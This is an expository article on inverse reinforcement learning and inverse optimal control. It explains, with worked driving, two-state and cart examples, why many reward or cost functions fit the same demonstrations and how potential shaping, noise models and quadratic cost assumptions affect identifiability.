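# Learning reward and cost functions from demonstrations: why the answer is ambiguous, and how bias terms and priors resolve it

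## What does it mean to learn a reward or cost function from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, from demonstrations. Demonstrations are sequences of the situations the agent was in and the actions it took there. The researcher assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time, and tries to recover a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation and action. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control (IOC), and usually study it in systems that move continuously, such as an aircraft or an arm. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so they look for a cost function that the agent minimises.

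Demonstrations rarely determine a unique reward function. Many reward functions, some of them absurd, explain the same behaviour equally well, and even more do when the demonstrations cover only part of what the agent does.

### The decision problem

Most of this work describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. For someone driving across a city to work, the state $s$ is what matters for the next choice, here the junction the driver has reached. The action $a$ is the road the driver takes out of it. The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that this action leads to the next state $s'$. A road normally leads to the next junction, but a closure or a missed turn may put the driver somewhere else. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores the choice, and is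 lower for roads that take longer and perhaps higher for roads with a good view. A reward $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that an agent starting in $s$ can expect from following it:

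$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state; write $V(s)$ for that highest value. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Suppose the driver can leave a junction by the motorway, with reward −2, or by the coast road, with reward −5. The motorway leads to a congested junction with value −10, and the coast road leads to a quiet one with value −6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Q-values are $-2 + 0.9(-10) = -11$ for the motorway and $-5 + 0.9(-6) = -10.4$ for the coast road. The coast road is therefore the better choice, even though its immediate reward is lower.

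Anyone who knows the reward and the transition probabilities can, in principle, compute the best policy. Reinforcement learning and optimal control provide methods for this forward problem, which goes from reward to behaviour. The inverse problem goes from behaviour to reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as finding the reward that best explains a set of observed trajectories, given a Markov decision process with the reward left out.

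### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitation learning fits a rule from states to actions, using the demonstrations as examples. It does not infer a reward or assume that the actions serve any purpose. This may be enough for a driver in a city that never changes. If a bridge closes, the rule still directs the driver onto it, but someone who knows what the driver cares about can work out a new route. Arora and Doshi make the more general point that even a small change in the randomness of the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

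Economists value the inverse problem for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. A research team instead estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to compute how they would behave under tax rates Denmark had never tried.

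A second reason is that people find rewards hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify how the different aims trade off. Arora and Doshi try writing a reward for a car that makes room for another car joining a motorway. They give +1 for any action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for any that increases the difference. This covers one aspect of a good merge but omits the distance between the cars, and each such omission means more tuning by hand. Google Maps used demonstrations instead of hand-tuning. According to Rawat and Rust, its researchers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

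The argument for transferring a learned reward to a new environment or task holds only if the learned reward is the agent's actual reward. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can imply identical behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place but different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. Someone who only wants to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour in the same environment can accept this ambiguity, but copying the behaviour directly would then work nearly as well.

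### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. The simplest assumption is exact optimality, meaning that the agent takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Much of the theory relies on this assumption, and it is a reasonable description of a well-designed controller.

The assumption of exact optimality fits people badly. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust began with a model in which the state was the mileage since the last replacement. If Zurcher were exactly optimal under this model, he would replace every engine as soon as its mileage passed a fixed threshold. He actually replaced engines at anything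 from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, a spread that no cost function in the model could explain.

Rust's remedy was to suppose that Zurcher knew things about each engine that the odometer did not show. Each option then carries an extra random term, visible to the decision maker and hidden from the statistician, and the agent picks the option with the largest sum of Q-value and hidden term. If the hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the probability of each choice has a simple form:

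$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

This is the softmax model, which economists call the multinomial logit. The Q-values are computed as before, except that the value of a state becomes $V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, a smoothed version of the maximum. A larger $\sigma$ makes the choices noisier. With the driver's two Q-values fixed at −11 and −10.4, the driver takes the coast road on about 65 per cent of mornings when $\sigma=1$ and on more than 99 per cent when $\sigma=0.1$. As $\sigma$ falls to zero, the softmax model approaches exact optimality.

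Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula from a different direction. In the maximum-entropy approach, which goes back to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, there are no hidden terms. The agent chooses its probabilities directly, and earns a bonus of $\sigma$ times their entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. In each state it maximises

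$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, makes $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equal to $Q(s,a)/\sigma$ plus a constant, which gives the same softmax formula. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that if the scales match and the hidden terms average zero, the two accounts produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. They are still different claims about the agent, and Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices.

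Both models are simplifications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the relation between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to capture fully, so whatever model a researcher adopts will be wrong to some degree and may lead to unsound inferences.

### Where the problem came from

Rudolf Kalman posed the control version of this problem in 1964: given a control law, find all the cost functions for which it is optimal. He solved it only for systems with linear dynamics that do not change over time, a quadratic cost, and a single control input that is a fixed linear function of the measured state. Engineers working under a NASA contract soon applied the same question to people at manual controls, assuming that the operator was optimising something and trying to work out what it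 was.

Rust came to the problem from econometrics, apparently independently. A large literature already covered how a company should replace ageing equipment, given its costs. In a footnote, Rust describes the bus study as solving the "inverse" of that problem, since it infers the costs from the replacement decisions. Some of those costs, such as the goodwill a bus company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on board, don't appear in the company's accounts. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

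In computer science, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) was the starting point. This three-page paper was motivated partly by modelling human and animal behaviour, and it cites work on foraging bees and the gaits of horses as well as Rust's work in economics. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. It also gave the first algorithms for recovering a reward, two for a policy known in full and one for a policy known only through a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell found the set of rewards to be large in every case, named this degeneracy as a key issue, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one member. Later, *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020)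 traced the links between the control and machine-learning branches, and Rawat and Rust did the same for machine learning and economics. Terminology still varies somewhat. Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" to mean learning the agent's policy, whereas control theorists since Kalman have used it to mean recovering the agent's cost.

### Too little data, or data that cannot answer

A researcher may be unsure of a reward for two quite different reasons, and only one of them goes away with patience.

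One source of uncertainty is sampling error. Suppose the driver follows the softmax model with $\sigma=1$ and takes the coast road with probability 0.65. The observed frequency will typically be off by about five percentage points after 100 recorded mornings and by about half a point after 10,000. The logarithm of the ratio of the two roads' choice probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, divided by $\sigma$, so with enough mornings the researcher learns that the coast road's Q-value is higher by about 0.6.

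The other is a failure of identifiability. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one candidate. In the example above, the coast road itself was worse by 3 but led to a place that was better by 3.6 after discounting, which gave the gap of 0.6. A driver who is indifferent between the roads themselves, but for whom the coast road leads somewhere better by 0.6 after discounting, would make the same choices with the same frequencies. Choices at the other junctions don't distinguish the two drivers either, because the researcher can adjust the rewards there to compensate, which is called potential shaping. As Kang notes, no estimator can separate two rewards that generate identical data.

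If roadworks redirect both roads to the same junction, only the roads themselves matter, and the two explanations predict different behaviour. A driver who finds the coast road worse by 3 will take the motorway about 95 per cent of the time, while an indifferent driver will take it half the time. Ten thousand mornings of data from before the roadworks do not help us predict which will happen.

Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward in this example changes no choice in any city. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside such differences as "representational". They call unidentifiability "experimental" when the observed behaviour cannot distinguish rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and this is the kind that threatens transfer.

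Sampling error and weak identification can make each other worse. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This requires solving a system of linear equations, which is badly conditioned if the environments are too similar. Small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward, so no realistic amount of data is enough to recover it, even though it is identifiable in theory.

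### Two kinds of partial demonstration

The example so far assumes that the driver passes through every relevant junction and that the record includes every turn. Real demonstrations fall short of this in two ways.

The agent may never visit some states. If a commuter lives and works south of the river, records of her commute won't show how she would drive in the northern suburbs, however many months they cover. Rust's records have a similar gap, since no engine in them ran much past 387,000 miles before Zurcher replaced it. The data don't determine what the agent would do in unvisited states, and they leave much of the reward there undetermined too. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) therefore redefines the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal, so that it no longer requires knowing what the agent would do in states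 it never visits.

How serious this is depends on the model of the demonstrator. An exactly optimal agent may never visit some states, which makes the problem one of identifiability. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, so it will eventually reach every state that any sequence of actions can reach, and formally the problem is only one of sampling. In practice, the probabilities can be too small for this to help. An action whose Q-value is $20\sigma$ below the best comes up about twice in a billion choices.

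The other shortfall is a gap in the recording of what the agent did, as when the driver's phone loses its signal in a tunnel. Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL assumes perfectly observed trajectories, and they treat incomplete perception as an extension of the basic problem. Rust's data have gaps of this kind too. Madison bought its oldest buses in 1972 and the records begin in December 1974, so the early history of those engines is missing. The recorder may also never capture some variable that the agent acts on, such as whatever Zurcher knew about an engine beyond its mileage.

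A researcher can infer more about a gap in the recording than about a state the driver never visited. The driver entered the tunnel at one known place and time and came out at another, and only some routes connect the two. But if the researcher mistakes the gap for a road the driver avoids, the learned reward will penalize tunnels even though the driver never disliked them.

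## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

Even if a researcher knows the agent's exact policy in every state, as well as the transition probabilities and the discount factor, many reward functions still fit that policy.

A world with two states can show how different reward functions explain the same behaviour. In each state, the agent can either stay or switch to the other state. Each step that starts in state 2 earns a reward of 1, each step that starts in state 1 earns 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. An optimal agent switches out of state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever, for a discounted return of 10 starting from state 2 and 9 starting from state 1. The researcher knows which actions the agent takes and what they do, but not the rewards.

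### If the agent is exactly optimal

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one the researcher observed. Any other constant reward has the same effect. The observed policy is also optimal under a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the researcher saw it do, and 0 otherwise. The reward for matching must be the same in every state, because an unusually large one in some state could lead the agent to depart from the observed behaviour to reach it. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies the value of every policy by that number.

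For rewards that depend only on the state, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a complete description of what fits. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that the observed action has the name $a_1$ in every state, which loses no generality. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The value of always taking $a_1$ then satisfies

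$$V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, starts the rest of the derivation from Bellman's test of optimality: a policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain in any state by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. The immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the expected value of the next state, which must be at least as high after $a_1$ as after any other action $a$. In matrix form this is $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$, and substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

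$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action } a$$

Each row is an inequality for one state and one alternative action. The inequalities are linear in $R$, so adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another solution. The solutions therefore form a cone, which contains the zero reward and every constant reward.

In the two-state world, $a_1$ is whichever button leaves the agent in state 2. Both inequalities then reduce to $R(2)\ge R(1)$, so half of all possible state rewards explain the agent's behaviour. The behaviour shows which state is better, but not by how much or whether either state is good. For example, a reward of −51 in state 1 and −50 in state 2 would explain it. Assuming that the agent has only one optimal policy makes the inequality strict, which removes the constant rewards but leaves almost all the others. Ng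 and Russell's rules of thumb are for choosing among those that remain.

There is more freedom still if the reward can depend on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the rewards that share a set of optimal policies. For a reward $r(s,a)$, their result amounts to the following recipe. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Choose a loss $g(s,a)$ for each action, which is zero for the optimal actions and positive for the others. Then set

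$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-g(s,a)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next state $s'$, given $s$ and $a$. The number $v(s)$ turns out to be the value of the state, and $g(s,a)$ is what the agent would lose by taking action $a$ once and behaving optimally afterwards. Exact optimality tells the researcher where the losses are zero. It puts no upper limit on the others, and no restriction at all on $v$.

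### What a softmax agent gives away

A softmax agent makes mistakes, and it makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Its errors therefore carry information about the sizes of the losses. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

This has the same form as the recipe above, with $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in place of the free loss $g(s,a)$. The researcher can now calculate every loss from the choice probabilities, so only the values are undetermined.

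A constant reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it predicts that the agent will press every button equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects to the constant reward as a stock example because it suggests that rewards are unidentifiable under every model of the agent, when some models can rule out a constant reward. With $\sigma=1$, the agent in the two-state world leaves state 1 with probability 0.71 and stays in state 2 with the same probability, which no constant reward can produce.

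Rescaling can also be detected, since a softmax agent with doubled rewards favours better options more strongly. But the researcher has to know $\sigma$ to detect it, because doubling $\sigma$ along with the rewards restores the original choice probabilities. According to Skalse and Abate, assuming the wrong $\sigma$ only rescales the learned reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

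### Potential shaping

The values are a different matter. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its potential, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ the discounted extra rewards are $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. When these are added up, every term cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent cannot change its starting state.

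Kang gives a short proof for the softmax model, here with the sign of $\Phi$ reversed. Let $Q$ and $V$ belong to the original reward $r$, and try $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ as the Q-values for $r'$. Subtracting the same number from every action's Q-value lowers the smoothed maximum by that number, so the matching value function is $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
r'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'(s')]
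&=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]\\
&=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)=Q'(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

So $Q'$ satisfies the equation that defines the Q-values for $r'$. That equation has only one solution, because each application of it shrinks the distance between any two candidates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. In the softmax formula, the factor $\exp(-\Phi(s)/\sigma)$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the two rewards produce the same policy. The same argument holds for an exactly optimal agent, with an ordinary maximum in place of the smoothed one.

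The converse also holds for a softmax agent: two rewards that produce the same policy must differ by potential shaping. Call the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$. Write each reward as $\sigma\log\pi$ plus its value terms, as above, and subtract. The policies are identical, so the logarithms vanish:

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\big[V_1(s)-V_2(s)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(s')-V_2(s')\big]$$

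This is potential shaping with $\Phi=V_2-V_1$. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove the version for agents that receive an entropy bonus. They also show that for every function $v$, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function.

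Counting the unknowns also shows that the reward is ambiguous. The researcher must find $|S||A|$ rewards, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $|S|$ numbers undetermined, one for each state's value. In a city of 1,000 junctions with three roads out of each, the researcher wants 3,000 rewards and has 2,000 numbers to find them from. One of the 1,000 missing numbers is harmless, since it only adds a constant to every reward. Econometricians often supply the missing numbers by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each state, the "anchor action". The shortfall is far larger if the researcher must also infer the agent's beliefs about the transitions, a case that Rawat and Rust include in their count, because a full table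 of transition probabilities for this city has three million entries.

Since the value function can be anything, it can be zero. The reward is then simply

$$\hat r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Rawat and Rust use this example, with $\sigma=1$, to show that a perfect fit proves little. Anyone who knows the policy can write down this reward without considering what the agent wants. In the two-state world, the reward in both states is −0.34 for the button that leaves the agent in state 2 and −1.24 for the other button. These values don't reflect that state 2 is better for the agent.

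The log-policy reward has a value function of zero whatever the transition probabilities are, because the choice probabilities in each state sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one future to another. It keeps choosing with the old probabilities however the environment changes, so learning this reward amounts to imitation learning.

### How an equivalent reward fails when the environment changes

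Besides preserving the old behaviour, potential shaping can cause a worse problem. In the earlier example of the exactly optimal agent in the two-state world, if $\Phi(1)=0$ and $\Phi(2)=10$, the reward for switching out of state 1 becomes $0+0.9\times10-0=9$. The other rewards are calculated in the same way.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Stay" in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Switch" in state 1 | 0 | 9 |
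| "Stay" in state 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Switch" in state 2 | 1 | −9 |

The shaped reward leads to the same policy. From state 1, switching gives 9 at once and nothing afterwards, while staying only delays the 9. From state 2, switching out gives −9 and coming back regains only $0.9\times9=8.1$, a net loss. A softmax agent would also behave the same under both rewards, because under each of them the better button's Q-value is 0.9 higher than the other's in both states.

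Now suppose the effects of the two buttons are exchanged in state 1, so that "stay" takes the agent to state 2 and "switch" leaves it in state 1. With the true reward, the agent presses "stay" in both states and ends up in state 2 as before. With the shaped reward, it presses "switch" in state 1, collects 9, remains in state 1 and repeats this forever, for a discounted total of $9/(1-0.9)=90$. This total is so large that an agent starting in state 2 accepts the penalty of 9 to move to state 1. Under the true reward, that agent gives up 1 on every step and gains nothing in return.

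The failure comes from attaching the extra reward to a button. If the researcher had written the shaped reward as 9 for moving from state 1 to state 2, whichever button causes the move, the agent would have coped with the exchange. This is the setting of the original shaping theorem, in which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same in every environment if the extra reward depends on the states before and after each step. But before the exchange, pressing "switch" in state 1 and moving to state 2 always happened together, so no demonstration could show which of the two earned the reward.

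A reward that explains the behaviour at one discount factor can produce different behaviour at another, even if the buttons keep their effects. With $\Phi(2)=-10$ instead, and still with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent receives $-9$ for entering state 2, 2 for each step it stays there, and 11 for leaving. The old policy is still optimal. But if someone uses this reward to plan for an agent with $\gamma=0.5$, staying forever is worth only 4, which is less than the 11 for leaving. The agent leaves state 2, and returning is never worthwhile. Under the true reward, it would stay there at either discount factor.

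### What other kinds of data leave open

Evidence about a reward can come from the actions someone chooses. It can also come from a person comparing two recordings of behaviour and saying which is better, as people do when they train AI systems from human preferences. Skalse and colleagues treat all such sources in the same way, as functions that take a reward and return the data that unlimited observation would yield. If a function returns the same data for two rewards, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

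Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which adds an ambiguity that the formulas above do not have. If an action can lead to several states, the researcher can raise the reward for one and lower it for another without changing any Q-value, as long as the average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this $S'$-redistribution. It also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen in the environment.

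The table gives their main results for unlimited data in one fixed environment. A whole trajectory begins in one of the agent's possible starting states, while a fragment can begin anywhere and be as short as one step.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Q-values of a policy | Redistribution over next states |
| Softmax policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
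| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact total reward of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with zero potential in the starting states; any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
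| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

In the last two rows, the noisy comparisons are more informative than the noiseless ones, for the same reason as with the softmax agent. In this model, a person comparing two fragments errs more often when the fragments' total rewards are close, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. A person who never errs reveals only the order. Noise helps only if it has exactly this form and the researcher sees each comparison often enough to measure its error rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information.

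If a person can judge a single step on its own, comparing fragments also saves the researcher from having to separate the reward of an action from the value of the state it leads to. Observed choices always depend on both, so the softmax policy does not determine the potential.

### Which ambiguities matter

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on how the researcher will use the reward. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, a data source is good enough for a use if any two rewards that it cannot distinguish lead to the same result in that use.

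Data from a softmax agent are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because neither potential shaping nor redistribution changes which policies are optimal. Data from an exactly optimal agent are sufficient only if the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. If it always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the researcher cannot tell whether the actions are tied or the agent prefers the one it picks. A reward of zero everywhere then also fits the data, and a system that maximises that reward may do anything. Noiseless comparisons can also be insufficient when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that someone ranks A above B and B above C does not tell us whether they would take B over an even chance of A or C.

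A more demanding use is to rank all policies, including the bad ones. Learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and the researcher would like the policy they reach to be nearly as good as the best. Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax policy determines the whole ranking in its own environment, whereas optimal behaviour does not, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions. Someone who always orders the same dish shows that it is their favourite, but not which other dishes they dislike. An algorithm that has to choose a substitute could therefore pick one of those.

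Transferring a learned reward to a new environment is its most demanding use. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, redistribution can give the action any average reward in the new environment. Suppose an action takes a robot home with probability 0.9 and into a ditch with probability 0.1, and the demonstrations fix its average reward at 1. A reward of 1 for either outcome fits, but so does a reward of 102 for reaching home and −908 for the ditch. If rain raises the chance of the ditch to 0.2, the action still averages 1 under the first reward but averages −100 under the second.

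Skalse and Abate extend this by measuring the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees a small loss from following the wrong one. If the environment changes even slightly, some pair of rewards that fit the same demonstrations is at distance 1 in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

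These are worst cases over every reward that fits. When two environments are nearly alike, the rewards that cause them must contain very large numbers that almost cancel, as with the 102 and −908, and nothing in particular leads a learning algorithm to choose such rewards. The theorems rule out a guarantee from the data alone, so how well a method transfers in practice depends on which of the fitting rewards it tends to choose. Excluding rewards that depend on the next state would rule out redistribution but would not restore the guarantee, since the shaped reward in the two-state world depended only on the state and the button. More evidence can help, such as observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, as in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result.

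Rawat and Rust nevertheless cite work by economists showing that some predictions about new situations (counterfactuals) are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Shaping gives a simple example. Suppose the driver from the previous section is a softmax agent with a known $\sigma$, and the city introduces a toll on the motorway. The researcher also knows the toll's cost to the driver in units of reward. Subtracting this cost from the true reward and from a shaped version of it leaves two rewards that still differ by the same shaping terms. Both predict the same response to the toll because, unlike the roadworks, it does not change where any road leads.

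## When does an optimal controller reveal its cost function?

An exactly optimal agent reveals very little about its reward if that reward can be any function. Control engineers usually assume the cost is quadratic, which rules out most candidates and makes it possible to work out which ones remain.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control theorists write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, and both are lists of numbers. The next state is

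$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself and $B$ describes what the control does to it. For a cart on a track, $x$ could hold the cart's distance from a target and its velocity, and $u$ the push it receives. At every step the agent pays

$$x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$$

The matrix $Q$ penalises deviation from the target and $R$ penalises effort. $Q$ is positive semidefinite, so $x^\top Qx$ is never negative, and $R$ is positive definite, so any nonzero effort has a positive cost. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the total undiscounted cost over an infinite horizon.

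To find it, suppose that the lowest total cost from state $x$ has the form $x^\top Px$ for some symmetric matrix $P$. The best control then minimises the cost of this step plus the cost of everything afterwards:

$$x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru+(Ax+Bu)^\top P(Ax+Bu)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives a control proportional to the state:

$$u=-Kx,\qquad K=(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

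$K$ is the feedback gain. Substituting this control back into the expression above must return $x^\top Px$, which gives the Riccati equation for $P$:

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

Someone who watches the controller long enough can learn $K$, and the inverse problem is to get from $K$ back to $Q$ and $R$.

With one state and one control, all the matrices are single numbers. If $a=b=1$, the control simply adds to the state, and the Riccati equation reduces to $p^2=q(r+p)$, with gain $k=p/(r+p)$. Weights $q=1$ and $r=2$ give $p=2$ and $k=0.5$, so the controller halves its distance from the target at each step. Weights $q=10$ and $r=20$ give $p=20$ and again $k=0.5$. The gain depends only on the ratio of the weights, and it determines that ratio, because solving the two equations for $q/r$ gives $q/r=k^2/(1-k)$.

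The same equations show that $k$ lies between 0 and 1, so a controller with $k=1.2$, which overshoots the target at every step, is not optimal for any quadratic cost of this form. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, any policy is optimal for some reward.

### A second cost with the same gain

If there are more states than controls, the scale of the cost is no longer the only thing the gain leaves open. Keep $R$ as it is, choose a symmetric matrix $M$ with $MB=0$, and let

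$$Q'=Q+M-A^\top MA$$

If $Q'$ is still positive semidefinite, it gives the same gain as $Q$. To see this, try $P'=P+M$ in the Riccati equation. Because $MB=0$, the products $B^\top P'B$ and $B^\top P'A$ are the same as before, and so is the gain. The rest of the right-hand side becomes

$$Q+M-A^\top MA+A^\top PA+A^\top MA-\dots=P+M$$

where the dots stand for the last term of the Riccati equation, which has not changed. So $P'$ solves the equation for $Q'$.

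This is the control version of potential shaping, with $x^\top Mx$ as the potential. Since $MB=0$, the control cannot directly affect the next state's potential. The extra cost at each step is $x_t^\top Mx_t-x_{t+1}^\top Mx_{t+1}$. As before, these terms cancel over time, leaving only $x_0^\top Mx_0$, if the controller brings the system to rest. A potential with $MB\neq0$ would add products of state and control to the cost or change $R$, and the assumed form of the cost allows neither. With $n$ states and $m$ independent controls, $M$ has $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$ free entries. For a system with 12 states and four controls, $M$ has 36 free entries, while $Q$ has 78 separate entries. If there are as many controls as states, $M$ has no free entries.

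For the cart, let

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad R=1$$

so that at each step the velocity adds to the position and the push adds to the velocity. The condition $MB=0$ leaves only the top-left entry of $M$ free. Call it $\mu$. Starting from $Q=I$, which penalises squared position and squared velocity equally, the recipe gives

$$Q'=\begin{bmatrix}1&-\mu\\-\mu&1-\mu\end{bmatrix},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}\text{ for }\mu=0.5$$

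Both costs give the gain $K=(0.422,\ 1.244)$, but they penalise states differently. With $Q=I$, a cart one unit from the target has a cost of 2 whether it is moving towards the target or away from it at unit speed. With $Q'$, the cost is 2.5 if the cart is moving towards the target and 0.5 if it is moving away. An agent that minimises $Q'$ gains nothing by moving away, because the lower cost is offset at the next step, when the cart is further from the target. Any $\mu$ between about −1.62 and 0.62 keeps $Q'$ positive semidefinite, so an interval of costs explains the behaviour.

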